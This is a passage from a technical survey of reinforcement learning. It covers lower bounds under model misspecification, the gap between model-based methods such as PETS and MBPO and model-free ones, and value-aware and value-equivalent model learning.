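|p(s′ | s, a) − ψ(s′) · φ(s, a)| ≤ e and |R(s, a) − β · φ(s, a)| ≤ e

for all states and actions, with a separate β for each level. The tree satisfies this too. Only one state-action pair leads to each state s′, so ψ(s′) can be the feature vector of that pair. The bound on the number of trajectories is the same, as is the threshold of order √(H/d).

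Du and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a weak condition on the transitions, because it limits the error for each next state separately. In the 36-level tree, the errors for a single action in the second-last level add up to nearly 200 million, whereas two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total. The approximating function is therefore far from a probability distribution, and no dynamics model trained by maximum likelihood would resemble it.

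However, the bound holds even if the agent knows the whole transition function and can start from any state, since it still doesn't know which leaf has the reward. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a distribution mismatch, because the agent doesn't know in which states its predictions need to be accurate. If the agent explores the leaves uniformly, Ross and Bagnell's coverage factor for the optimal policy is 34 billion. One demonstration that ends at the rewarding leaf would solve the problem.

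An agent that knows the reward function can face the same search. Suppose one leaf leads to a "win" state with reward 1 and every other leaf leads to a "lose" state with reward 0. The agent knows these rewards and every transition up to the leaves. A model that predicts a win with probability θ · φ(s, a), with negative values set to zero, can be within e of the truth at every leaf, but the agent still has to find the winning leaf.

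### Informative and uninformative features

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, asked how this result fits with older proofs that learning is efficient when a linear model is accurate enough. They treat the leaves as k separate actions and show that whether learning is efficient depends on e·√d. Random features achieve error e once e·√d is at least √(8 ln k), so an error of that size is no evidence that the features carry any information about the reward. A few features that achieve a much smaller error must be informative. When e·√d is at most 1/100, Van Roy and Dong's algorithm finds an action within 1/4 of the best after a number of trials roughly proportional to d.

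For d = 10,000 and 34 billion leaves, the features can be uninformative if e is above about 0.14, and the efficient algorithm is guaranteed to work if e is below 0.0001. Van Roy and Dong chose the second condition for simplicity and expect efficient learning to be possible for somewhat larger e.

Lattimore and colleagues gave a sharper account of the trade-off. For rewards without noise, their method is as follows:

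1. Choose a small set of actions whose feature vectors cover all directions well, and give each action a a weight ρ(a).
2. Observe the reward of each chosen action.
3. Fit θ by least squares with these weights.
4. Take the action with the highest predicted reward.

The prediction for any action b is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. Each observed reward can differ from the best linear function by up to e, and least squares may magnify these differences when it extrapolates to b. Writing a and b for the feature vectors, the resulting error is at most

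e · √(bᵀG⁻¹b), where G = Σ ρ(a) a aᵀ

The quantity bᵀG⁻¹b can be very large if the sampled actions hardly vary in the direction of b. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem (1960), from the design of experiments, shows that the actions can be weighted so that bᵀG⁻¹b is at most d for every action at once. Sampling about 4d·log log d + 16 actions is enough to keep it below 2d. Every prediction is then within e(1 + √(2d)) of the true value, and the value of the action with the highest prediction is within twice that distance of the best action's value.

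With d = 10,000, the method needs about 89,000 queries, however many actions there are, and loses at most 285e. Lattimore and colleagues also adapted the hidden-leaf argument to show what a smaller loss would cost with the worst possible features:

| Guaranteed loss, for d = 10,000 | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| 2e | more than 10^135 |
| 5e | more than 10^21 |
| 10e | at least 134,000 |
| 285e | at most 89,000 |

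The positive and negative results are compatible. In the tree with e = 0.2, the loss bound of 285e is 57, but no policy can lose more than 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. With e = 0.001, the guaranteed loss is at most 0.285, and the agent achieves this without exponential search. Misspecification multiplies the error by about √d, a factor absent from the supervised bound. This factor resembles the √H factor for efficient learning of sequence models.

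For tasks with many steps, Lattimore and colleagues assume that linear functions approximate the action values of every policy to within e and that the agent has a simulator of the true environment. The agent estimates a policy's values by running it from the chosen state-action pairs, extends the estimates to all other pairs by least squares, switches to the policy that looks best under these estimates, and repeats. The final loss is of order e·√d/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, and Lattimore and colleagues believe that no method can improve on this dependence on the horizon.

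### What exact realizability buys

If e is zero, the cost of learning depends on what the features represent exactly. The strongest assumption is that the transitions and rewards are linear, so that p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and R(s, a) = φ(s, a) · β. For any guess V at the value function, one step of lookahead then gives

R(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) = φ(s, a) · (β + Σ μ(s′)V(s′))

which is again linear in the features. A learner that works backwards from the last step can therefore fit every intermediate result without error.

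*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this property in an algorithm that needs no simulator. The algorithm fits action values by least squares and adds a bonus for feature directions with little data, so that the agent tries them. Its regret, the total return lost relative to the optimal policy, is of order √(d³H³T) after T steps in episodes of length H, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per step therefore goes to zero as T grows, and the bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. The algorithm needs to estimate only the expected values of the next state, not the full transition distribution, which could take unlimited data to estimate accurately when there are infinitely many states.

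Jin and colleagues also analysed dynamics that are only approximately linear. They measure the error ζ by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and allow the rewards to be off by up to ζ as well. This error adds to the regret bound a term of order ζdHT, which grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. The agent may therefore keep losing about ζdH² per episode, however long it learns. With d = 100, H = 10 and ζ = 0.0001, this loss is about 1 out of a maximum return of 10.

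Learning is much harder if only the optimal action values are linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that the number of samples needed can be exponential in the feature dimension d or the horizon H, even with a simulator. Their construction again uses nearly orthogonal features, this time for an exponentially large set of actions. The best action's advantage is tiny at the last step, where random rewards hide it, and grows towards the start of the episode. The intermediate results of backward learning need not be linear, so Jin and colleagues' argument does not apply.

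This result requires randomness in the environment. Weisz and colleagues cite a proof by Wen and Van Roy that if the environment is deterministic and the optimal values are exactly linear, a learner chooses suboptimal actions in at most d episodes. The hidden-leaf tree is also deterministic, so the small approximation error there accounts for the increase from d episodes with mistakes to billions of trials.

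Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, showed that a clear advantage for the best action helps only if the agent has a simulator. In their environment, each step ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least one half. The agent can learn about the best action only by picking it from exponentially many actions or by reaching the last step before the useful part ends. A simulator lets the agent start at the last step, while an agent without one almost never gets that far.

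| What the features represent exactly | Samples needed with a simulator | Samples needed without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions and rewards | polynomial | polynomial |
| Optimal action values, with a clear best action | polynomial | exponential |
| Optimal action values only | exponential | exponential |
| Optimal policy only | exponential | exponential |

The exponential entries are worst cases. Du and colleagues proved the result in the last row by modifying the tree. A class that contains the true dynamics therefore helps a learner far more than one that contains only the optimal values or the optimal policy.

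### Conditions that soften the worst case

Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the demanding requirement of an error bound in every state with a bound on the average error in the states that each policy visits. The model may then be badly wrong in states that no policy visits often. Their model-based algorithm fits the expected value of the next state and plans with the most favourable model consistent with the data. For models that mix d known transition distributions, its loss per episode settles at about √d·H·ζ, where ζ is now the average error. The agent does not need to know ζ in advance, because it can start with a large guess and halve it until the estimated return changes more than the theory allows.

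The condition is stricter than "small on average" suggests, because it also limits the average fourth power of the error. If a policy spends a fraction p of its time in states where the error is 1, then p can be at most ζ⁴, which is one step in 10,000 for ζ = 0.1. In the hidden-leaf tree, the condition is only slightly weaker than bounding the error at every leaf, because each leaf has a policy that reaches it in every episode.

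Learning is easier when the gap in value between the best action and the others is large compared with the model's error. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, consider approximately linear dynamics in which the best action in each state beats every worse one by at least Δ. If the error ζ is below roughly Δ/(√d·H²), their algorithm has a total regret of order d³H⁵/Δ over any number of episodes. The term that grows with time in the bound of Jin and colleagues disappears, because errors this small do not prevent the agent from identifying the best action. But with d = 10,000 and H = 36, ζ has to be about 130,000 times smaller than Δ. In the tree, the optimal action has an advantage of 1 all along the path to the reward, but this does not help when e = 0.2.

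Sparsity also lowers the loss, but reaching that lower loss takes more queries. Suppose a linear function of two of the 10,000 features is within e of the rewards, but the agent does not know which two. It can apply the method of Lattimore and colleagues to each of the 50 million pairs, try the action that each fit recommends, and keep the best. The fit for the right pair guarantees a loss of at most 4.8e. This takes up to 200 million queries, whereas a loss of 5e without sparsity can take more than 10^21. With s relevant features out of d, the number of subsets grows roughly as d^s, so the approach soon becomes impractical. Lattimore and colleagues are "only modestly optimistic" about sparsity, which helps little even when the linear model is exact.

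In some problems, an agent can choose the best action even when its model has very large errors. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 20 and 18. The model predicts 3θ for the first action and θ for the second. Even the θ that minimizes the larger of the two errors is off by 8.5 on both actions, more than four times the difference between their rewards. But a least-squares fit gives a θ between 6.7 and 18, depending on how often the agent has tried each action, so the model always ranks the first action higher. If the true rewards were 18 and 20, the fitted θ would again be positive, and the agent would still prefer the first action, even though the second would be better.

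Banerjee and Gopalan call a problem robust if the fitted model ranks the best action first for every mix of data. In such problems, standard algorithms that occasionally explore have an average loss that goes to zero, however large the model's error is. The problem of two slot machines modeled with a single success probability is not robust, because the decision depends on how much of the data comes from each machine. For tasks with several steps, Banerjee and Gopalan prove a similar result about learning action values from data gathered by a fixed policy. Checking the condition requires knowing the true rewards, so it can help explain why a wrong model worked, but an agent cannot use it to confirm in advance that its model will work.

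### Neural dynamics models

Du and colleagues note that the lower bounds also apply to neural networks, because linear functions of fixed features are a special case of them. No algorithm can guarantee efficient learning in every environment that some network approximates to within e. This result concerns the hardest environment, so it does not imply that a network with a 1% error will fail to control a robot. The tree is hard partly because the agent gets no reward until it finds the right leaf. If every correct turn gave a small reward, 35 episodes would be enough to find the leaf among 34 billion.

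Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological, because almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. But a trained network's features are not random, and they can become informative wherever the agent has relevant data, though not about an outcome that it has never observed and cannot predict from that data. The lower bounds are therefore most relevant to rare rewards and transitions, such as the single leaf that leads to a win.

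The upper bounds cannot be used to certify neural models either. They require a limit on the error in every state or under every policy, but a test on held-out data measures only the average error on the kind of data already recorded. Most also assume fixed features. If we treat the 10,000 features in a network's last layer as fixed, and assume rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound of Lattimore and colleagues is informative only when e is below about 0.0035.

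Li and Yang do cover general model classes, replacing d with the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which the prediction at each pair remains uncertain even when the predictions at all earlier pairs are nearly known. The guarantee is useful only if this number is small for the network being used. Their algorithm must also search for the most favourable model among all those that fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, which would be very hard for a large network.

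## Final performance of model-based and model-free methods

Theory neither guarantees that neural dynamics models will work nor shows that they won't, so researchers have to compare methods by experiment. They usually report that model-based methods learn faster but level off at lower performance than model-free ones. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as better sample complexity (fewer interactions needed) but worse asymptotic performance, the level an agent reaches when more experience no longer helps.

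Misspecification would produce this pattern, but so would several other faults. Some model-based methods have matched or beaten model-free ones since researchers first described the gap.

### Why an agent stops improving

Suppose that after n real transitions, a model-based agent falls short of the optimal return by 20 + 1,000/√n and a model-free agent by 5 + 10,000/√n. The terms with n are estimation error, which shrinks with more data, while the constants are error that remains however much data the agent collects. After 10,000 transitions, the model-based agent is ahead, with a shortfall of 30 against 105. The shortfalls are equal at 360,000 transitions, and after a million the model-free agent is ahead, with a shortfall of 15 against 21.

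A misspecified dynamics model would explain the constant of 20, just as it explained the plateau on the windy cart-pole. A model-free agent avoids this error because it learns from the next states that the environment actually produced, but it has approximation errors too. Its value network may be unable to represent the optimal action values, its policy network may be unable to represent the best policy, and an ambiguous camera image limits both networks as much as it limits a dynamics model. If these errors made the model-free constant 25 instead of 5, the model-free agent would never catch up.

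Performance can also plateau because of the data. In 2019, researchers who benchmarked a range of model-based methods identified three main obstacles: the "dynamics bottleneck", the choice of planning horizon, and the handling of tasks that can end early. In *Planning with Exploration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe the bottleneck as an agent getting stuck at a local optimum and no longer improving with further interaction. They attribute it to errors in the predicted reward of whole trajectories and argue that more exploration reduces these errors. Their exploring agent suffered less from the bottleneck. When better data let an agent improve with the same model class, its earlier performance loss was due to learning bias.

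### PETS

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) tried to close the gap in final performance between model-based and model-free methods. They saw a problem with both of the usual kinds of model. Gaussian processes, which interpolate smoothly between recorded transitions, learn from little data but struggle with abrupt changes, such as a robot's foot striking the ground. Neural networks can represent such changes but overfit small datasets.

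Chua and colleagues' agent, PETS, uses an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over next states. To evaluate an action sequence, PETS simulates 20 random trajectories and averages their rewards. They compared it with two widely used model-free algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), on four simulated tasks: a cart-pole, two robot-arm tasks and the half-cheetah. PPO learns only from data gathered by its latest policy, while SAC also reuses older transitions. PETS matched PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials on all four tasks. On the half-cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO.

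Because the learning curves plot the highest reward so far, averaged over ten runs, they can't show an agent getting worse. The result still contradicts the idea that a learned dynamics model always limits final performance.

Chua and colleagues also varied the model. The ensemble of probabilistic networks did best on all tasks except the cart-pole, and a single network that predicts one next state did worst. Using only an ensemble or only probabilistic outputs gave results in between. Probabilistic outputs enlarge the model class, while an ensemble mainly protects against overfitting. Both helped, so misspecification was probably not the only reason for the earlier gap.

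### Short rollouts from real states

PETS had trouble with higher-dimensional tasks such as Ant, a four-legged walker. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, handled these tasks by relying less on the model. Their algorithm, MBPO, works as follows:

1. Fit an ensemble of probabilistic networks to all real transitions by maximum likelihood.
2. Act in the environment with the current policy and store the transitions.
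3. Draw states at random from the store and simulate the current policy for k steps from each.
4. Train the policy and its value network on the simulated transitions with SAC, making 20 to 40 updates for each real step.

A rollout can start anywhere along a real trajectory, so the agent can learn about a 1,000-step task from rollouts of a few steps. The value network estimates the return after the rollout ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens this to evaluating a policy change with an economic model that is valid only locally.

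Janner and colleagues derived a bound to justify the short rollouts. Let J(π) be the real return of the new policy and J_k(π) its return under the branched scheme. Their bound simplifies to

J(π) ≥ J_k(π) − 2r_max · [γ^k · ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k · ε_m/(1 − γ)]

- r_max is the largest possible reward.
- ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that gathered the data. It is the largest total variation distance between their action probabilities in any state.
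- ε_m is the model's average error, also in total variation, on the states that the new policy visits.

The first term in the brackets arises because rollouts start from states that the old policy visited. Longer rollouts reduce this term but increase the second, which counts model error. One more step lowers the first term by γ^k · ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the second by ε_m/(1 − γ), so it tightens the bound only while

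γ^k · ε_π > ε_m

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m = 0.05 and 11 steps if ε_m = 0.09. If ε_m is 0.1 or more, the best choice under the bound is not to use the model.

The agent usually knows the model's error only on data from the old policy. The first version of the bound therefore replaces ε_m with that error plus 2ε_π, to allow for the change of policy. Each extra rollout step then always loosens the bound, so the best rollout length is zero for any model. To avoid this result, Janner and colleagues measured how quickly the error grows as the policy changes. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which supports using the smaller, measured value of ε_m.

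Even then, the bound is far too loose to guarantee improvement. In the 69-step example it subtracts about 1,690 · r_max, although two policies' returns can differ by at most 200 · r_max. The bound explains why an intermediate length might be best, but the evidence for MBPO's performance comes from its experiments.

In those experiments, MBPO matched the final performance of the best model-free methods on standard simulated locomotion tasks and learned much faster. On Ant, it performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC learned only slightly faster when it made a similarly high number of updates per real step without the model, so the extra updates alone do not explain MBPO's advantage.

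Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Janner and colleagues also found little sign of model exploitation. On Hopper, predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return.

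### Replacing the learned model with the true simulator

These comparisons change many things at once. A cleaner way to measure how much model error reduces final performance is to keep the algorithm fixed and replace its learned model with the environment's simulator. Any remaining shortfall must be caused by something other than model error.

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on a family of methods that use rollouts to improve value estimates. Value expansion simulates H steps from a state and adds the value network's estimate for the last one:

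R(s_0, a_0) + γR(s_1, a_1) + … + γ^(H−1) · R(s_(H−1), a_(H−1)) + γ^H · V(s_H)

Critic expansion uses such sums as training targets for the value network. Actor expansion improves the policy by computing how the sum changes with the policy's parameters, which requires gradients through the whole rollout. With H = 0, both reduce to SAC in these experiments.

The tasks were an inverted pendulum, a cart-pole swing-up, Hopper, the half-cheetah and Walker2d. The researchers tried horizons of up to 30 steps, with nine runs for each setting. An extended study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), combined the results across tasks. With critic expansion, the true simulator raised final performance by at most about 20% over both SAC and the learned model. With actor expansion, the true simulator did not improve final performance, and learning was slightly faster with the learned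 model. Performance peaked at horizons of five steps or fewer, even with the true simulator, so compounding error cannot explain why longer rollouts did not help.

Palenicek and colleagues looked for other explanations:

- Longer rollouts made the critic's targets more variable. But longer horizons still did not help when the researchers used a deterministic policy or averaged each target over 30 simulated trajectories.
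- Changing the discount factor on the pendulum made no difference.
- In actor expansion, gradients could explode over long rollouts. On the half-cheetah this began at 3 steps with the true simulator and at 20 with the learned model, so a more accurate model can be harder to optimise through.
- The average target was nearly the same for all horizons. The value network was already accurate enough that simulating further added little.

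Retrace, a model-free method that computes multi-step targets from stored real trajectories, did about as well as critic expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster. On four small Atari-style games, value expansion did not help even with the true simulator.

Value expansion had therefore already achieved most of what it could gain from a better model on these tasks. This result doesn't extend to agents such as MBPO, which the researchers excluded because a perfect model clearly helps them. With the true simulator, MBPO's simulated transitions would be as good as real ones, so it would in effect be SAC with unlimited data. It would need fewer real steps to learn, but there is no reason to expect it to exceed the level that SAC reaches with unlimited real data. An agent that plans with a correct model can surpass model-free ones, and the 2020 survey cites AlphaGo Zero, which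 plans with the known rules of Go, as evidence.

### When simulated data prevent learning

MBPO's early success was on one set of tasks, OpenAI Gym. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, also tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and uses the same physics engine. With the same settings and single-step rollouts, MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of the 15 DeepMind tasks, it never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned normally. On the other nine, it ranged from learning more slowly than SAC to matching it.

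MBPO without simulated data is just SAC, so the simulated data must have caused the failures. The rollouts were only one step long, which rules out compounding error along a rollout. A second algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, also failed on six DeepMind tasks, although it predicts learned features instead of raw states and builds on a different model-free method. It too learned well once the researchers removed the simulated data.

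Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then measured the models' error on stored transitions, as a percentage of the size of the true next observation and reward. The error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks and above 25% on the DeepMind tasks where MBPO failed. On the DeepMind hopper tasks it exceeded 100%, which is worse than the error from predicting zero for every quantity.

This is the strongest evidence in these comparisons that model error can keep an agent's performance far below that of its model-free counterpart. It does not show that the model class was too small, because the networks may have trained badly. That is a serious possibility, since the same architecture fitted Gym's hopper, which has similar physics. Lack of coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because the errors are large even on the training data. The failure also perpetuates itself, because a policy that doesn't improve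 never collects data from better behaviour.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call the gap fundamental because remedies for overestimated values, networks losing their ability to learn, and inaccurate models did not consistently close it. That conclusion is too strong for model-based learning in general. DreamerV3 also trains its policy on simulated trajectories and, as they note, has state-of-the-art sample efficiency on the DeepMind suite.

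### What a correct model class can save

If the model class contains the true dynamics, the model-based agent has no constant error to overcome and may keep its speed advantage. In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2019) studied a simple family of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They proved that an agent that fits a linear model and plans as if it were exact needs fewer samples than policy gradient, a model-free method, to reach the same performance. The gap is several factors of the state and action dimensions.

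Sun and colleagues proved in 2019 that the saving can even be exponential. For example, a lock might have a code of 20 binary digits and a lamp for each digit. Pressing a lamp's switch lights the lamp red if its digit is 0 and green if its digit is 1. The agent knows how the lamps work but not the code, so its model class contains one model for each of about a million possible codes. A model-based agent presses the 20 switches, rules out every model that predicted the wrong colours, and opens the lock.

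An agent that knows only the optimal value function for each code, and uses its observations only to look up these values, learns nothing from the colours of the lamps. Under any given code, the best plan is to enter that code at once, so the values do not depend on the lamps. The agent has to try codes one by one, which takes about half a million attempts on average. Sun and colleagues define model-free learning in this restricted way. A practical model-free network that receives the colours as input could learn to use them if it practised on many locks.

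*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization* (2022) compares two ways of using the same data to narrow down the candidate value functions. The first discards models that are inconsistent with the data and keeps the optimal value functions of the rest. The second tests the value functions directly against the data. The first never leaves more candidates than the second, and usually leaves fewer.

These advantages depend on realizability. Suppose one lamp is wired backwards and no model in the class allows for this. An agent that discards every contradicted model discards the correct code as soon as it presses that switch. The agent that tries every code still opens the lock, but slowly. This matches the original claim that the model-based agent is faster when its class is right and can end up worse when the class is wrong.

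### Current methods

The evidence no longer supports a general gap in final performance. PETS and MBPO closed it on the tasks where researchers first tested them, and recent model-based agents lead on some much harder ones. On the humanoid tasks of Song and colleagues, which have 61 action dimensions, their chunked model beat SAC and PPO on average. It also beat two strong model-based agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the second of which plans a few steps ahead in a latent space and uses a learned value function beyond that. Each result is an average over three runs. However, SAC and PPO date from 2018 and 2017, so beating them does not show that model-based methods would beat today's best model-free methods.

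The distinction between model-based and model-free methods has also become less clear. Song and colleagues' agent uses its model to improve the policy, but trains its value function on real rewards and real next states, as a model-free method would. Model error can therefore distort the policy over a short horizon without directly corrupting the value targets. MR.Q, a model-free algorithm from 2025, uses a model-based training objective in which its internal features are trained to predict the next features and the reward. It does not plan or simulate trajectories, and it is competitive with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on common benchmarks.

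Many recent results measure speed of learning and give little evidence about final performance. *M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that trains its policy inside a learned model. On Atari 100K, a set of 26 games, the agent gets 100,000 interactions per game, or about two hours of play. It was the first planning-free world-model agent to reach a human-level median score, and it exceeded human performance on 13 games. The test is too short to show whether a model-free agent would overtake it with more experience.

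The comparison also changes if computation is limited instead of data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that comparing MBPO and SAC on six DeepMind tasks would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor with the original MBPO code. Their faster version cut this to about four days. A model-based agent that needs a tenth of the data may still be slower when the environment is a fast simulator, but on a physical robot the benefit of needing less data can easily outweigh the extra computation.

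## Value-aware and value-equivalent models

In the survey by Wei and colleagues, the most common remedy for objective mismatch is to train the model on the values that the planner computes with it, so that the model is penalized only for errors that change those values.

### The value-aware loss

A planner that uses the Bellman operator needs only one thing from the dynamics model: the expected value of the next state, E[V(s′)], for each state and action. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed training the model on its error in this number. The agent doesn't know V before it has planned, so their loss takes the worst case over a set F of functions that the planner might use:

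L(m) = E[ max over V in F of (E_p[V(s′)] − E_m[V(s′)])² ]

E_p and E_m average over the next state under the environment and the model, and the outer expectation is over the state-action pairs in the training data.

A model with a very good likelihood also has a small value-aware loss. By Pinsker's inequality, its error in E[V(s′)] is at most √(2·KL(p ‖ m)) times the largest absolute value of V. But this bound can be very loose. For example, if F contains only constant functions, every model has a value-aware loss of zero, however badly it predicts.

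The maximum makes the loss conservative because the worst function in F may be one that the planner never uses, and it can differ between state-action pairs. Farahmand and colleagues derived a gradient for the case where the value functions are linear in fixed features. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the maximum is hard to find when the value function is a neural network.

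### Using the current value estimate

Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), avoids the maximum by fitting a new model at every step of value iteration:

1. Start with a guess V₀ at the value function, such as the highest immediate reward available in each state.
2. Choose the model that minimises the average of (V_k(s′) − E_m[V_k(s′)])² over the recorded transitions.
3. Use this model for one step of value iteration, which gives V_(k+1).
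4. Collect more data and repeat.

The iterative version requires less of the model class because each model has to be accurate only for the current value estimate, whereas the original loss needs a single model that is accurate for every V in F.

For step 2, Farahmand proved that when the model class is convex and V_k does not depend on the data, the learned model's squared error in the expected next value is at most that of the best model in the class, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The best model's error has a factor of 1 in this bound, whereas the corresponding factor for maximum likelihood in sequence models can grow with sequence length. However, more data cannot reduce the best model's error, and planning can amplify it. For γ = 0.99, the bound on the final policy's loss multiplies the largest error in any iteration by nearly 20,000 and by a coverage factor.

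### Smooth value functions and Wasserstein distance

One natural choice for F is the set of all functions that change by at most C per unit of distance between states. Such functions are called Lipschitz with constant C. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the value-aware loss for each state-action pair is then

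C² · W(p, m)²

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions. The proof uses a known duality: W is the largest difference between E_p[V] and E_m[V] that any function with constant 1 can produce. Multiplying the functions by C multiplies this difference by C.

They also showed that value iteration produces such functions if γL is below 1, where L is the largest factor by which transitions stretch distances. C is then the reward's Lipschitz constant divided by 1 − γL.

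The equivalence implies that a value-aware loss over all Lipschitz functions gains little. Reward affects the loss only through C, which multiplies every model's loss equally, so the choice of model depends on distances between states, not on reward. The loss handles near misses better than likelihood does. A deterministic model that misses a robot's next position by 0.001 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.001, while its divergence is infinite. But, like the bound of Dann and colleagues, the loss still penalizes errors in predicting irrelevant television static.

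A different measure of distance could change this. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the distance as a way to build in knowledge of which states are similar for the task. If the distance left out the television, the loss would too, but the designer would have to know beforehand that the television is irrelevant.

### The two slot machines refitted

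To apply the value-aware loss to the two slot machines, we can treat each outcome as a next state whose value is its payoff. Originally only B pays, so both outcomes of A have value 0, and errors about A cost nothing. The outcomes of B differ by 5. If F contains only this value function, a model with success probability q has a loss of

0.1 × (5(q − 0.1))²

The minimum is at q = 0.1, so the agent correctly declines to play B. Maximum likelihood gave q = 0.82, and the agent lost 3.5. But the improvement depends on F. If F contains all Lipschitz functions, and success and failure are equally far apart on both machines, the worst-case function also distinguishes the outcomes of A, and the minimum is again at q = 0.82.

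Now let A pay on the same terms as B, and let the agent decide separately whether to play each machine once. Playing A is worth 0.5 and playing B is worth −3.5. The agent should play A, which needs q above 0.8, and decline B, which needs q below 0.8. No model in the class leads to both decisions. Even with the correct value function, the value-aware loss is

0.9 × 25(0.9 − q)² + 0.1 × 25(q − 0.1)²

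and its minimum is at 0.82, the same as for maximum likelihood. The agent plays both machines and loses 3 on average.

The best policy available from this class is to decline both machines, for a return of 0. This is 0.5 less than the optimal return, a gap due to representational bias, which no training loss can remove. The other 3 points are learning bias. A value-aware loss can remove learning bias, but it does not here because it measures squared errors in value, not lost reward. At q = 0.79, the agent would decline both machines, but the loss is slightly higher (1.46 against 1.44).

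If B's payoffs were ten times as large as A's, errors about B would count a hundred times as much, and the minimum would move to q = 0.17. The agent would then decline both machines, so the learning bias would disappear, leaving only the representational bias of 0.5. With maximum likelihood, q would still be 0.82, and the agent would lose 34.5 on average.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined when a model is as good as the environment for a particular use. They choose a set Π of policies and a set F of functions of the state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every policy in Π and every function in F, one application of the Bellman operator gives the same result under both. If the rewards are known and Π covers every action in every state, this means that

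E_m[V(s′)] = E_p[V(s′)] for every state, every action and every V in F

If F contains only V*, the value function of the optimal policy, the condition is the same as that of Anand and colleagues with Δ = 0, and the model yields the optimal policy. But the agent does not know V*, so it has to use a larger set.

The robot's battery shows how the choice of F matters. As before, backing up leaves the charge at 20% or 100% with equal probability. Suppose that the only other possible level is 60%, and that the episode then ends and pays one point per percentage point of charge. A model gives the three levels probabilities x, y and z. It is value equivalent for this payoff if

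20x + 60y + 100z = 60

which holds whenever x = z. The true model, with x = z = 0.5, qualifies. So does a model that always predicts 60%.

If we add the square of the charge to F, the model must also match the true average of 5,200. The model that always predicts 60% gives 3,600, so it no longer qualifies, and only the true model remains.

Adding twice the charge plus 5 to the set of functions would change nothing. Expectations are linear, so a model that is right about two functions is right about every weighted sum of them. Any function of the three charge levels is a weighted sum of a constant, the charge and its square, so a model that is right about the charge and its square is right about all functions. Similarly, a policy that mixes actions gives the same mixture of Bellman updates, so one policy per action is enough to cover all policies.

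This property makes value equivalence practical for an agent whose value function is a weighted sum of d features. If the model is right about those d features, the agent cannot distinguish it from the true model. But the same property means that a small set F can rule out every wrong model. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 180 free parameters, nine for each state-action pair. If Π covers both actions, each new independent function fixes 20 of them, so nine functions leave only the true model.

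A misspecified class does not contain the true model, so as F and Π grow, it eventually contains no equivalent model. For example, a class of deterministic models contains one that gives the correct expected charge of the battery, but none that also gives the correct expected square of the charge. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that deterministic models can be sufficient for a single step of planning in a random environment. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals using only recorded data, can also predict states that differ from the real future state, as long as the value function gives them the right value.

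Each Bellman update during planning produces a new function, which may lie outside F. Grimm and colleagues proved that planning with an equivalent model yields the same solution as planning with the true one if Π contains all policies and the set of weighted sums of functions in F meets two conditions. The set must include the starting function, and applying a Bellman update to any function in it must produce another function in it. Otherwise, value iteration with the model may go wrong as early as the second update, even if the first is correct.

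### Experiments with limited capacity

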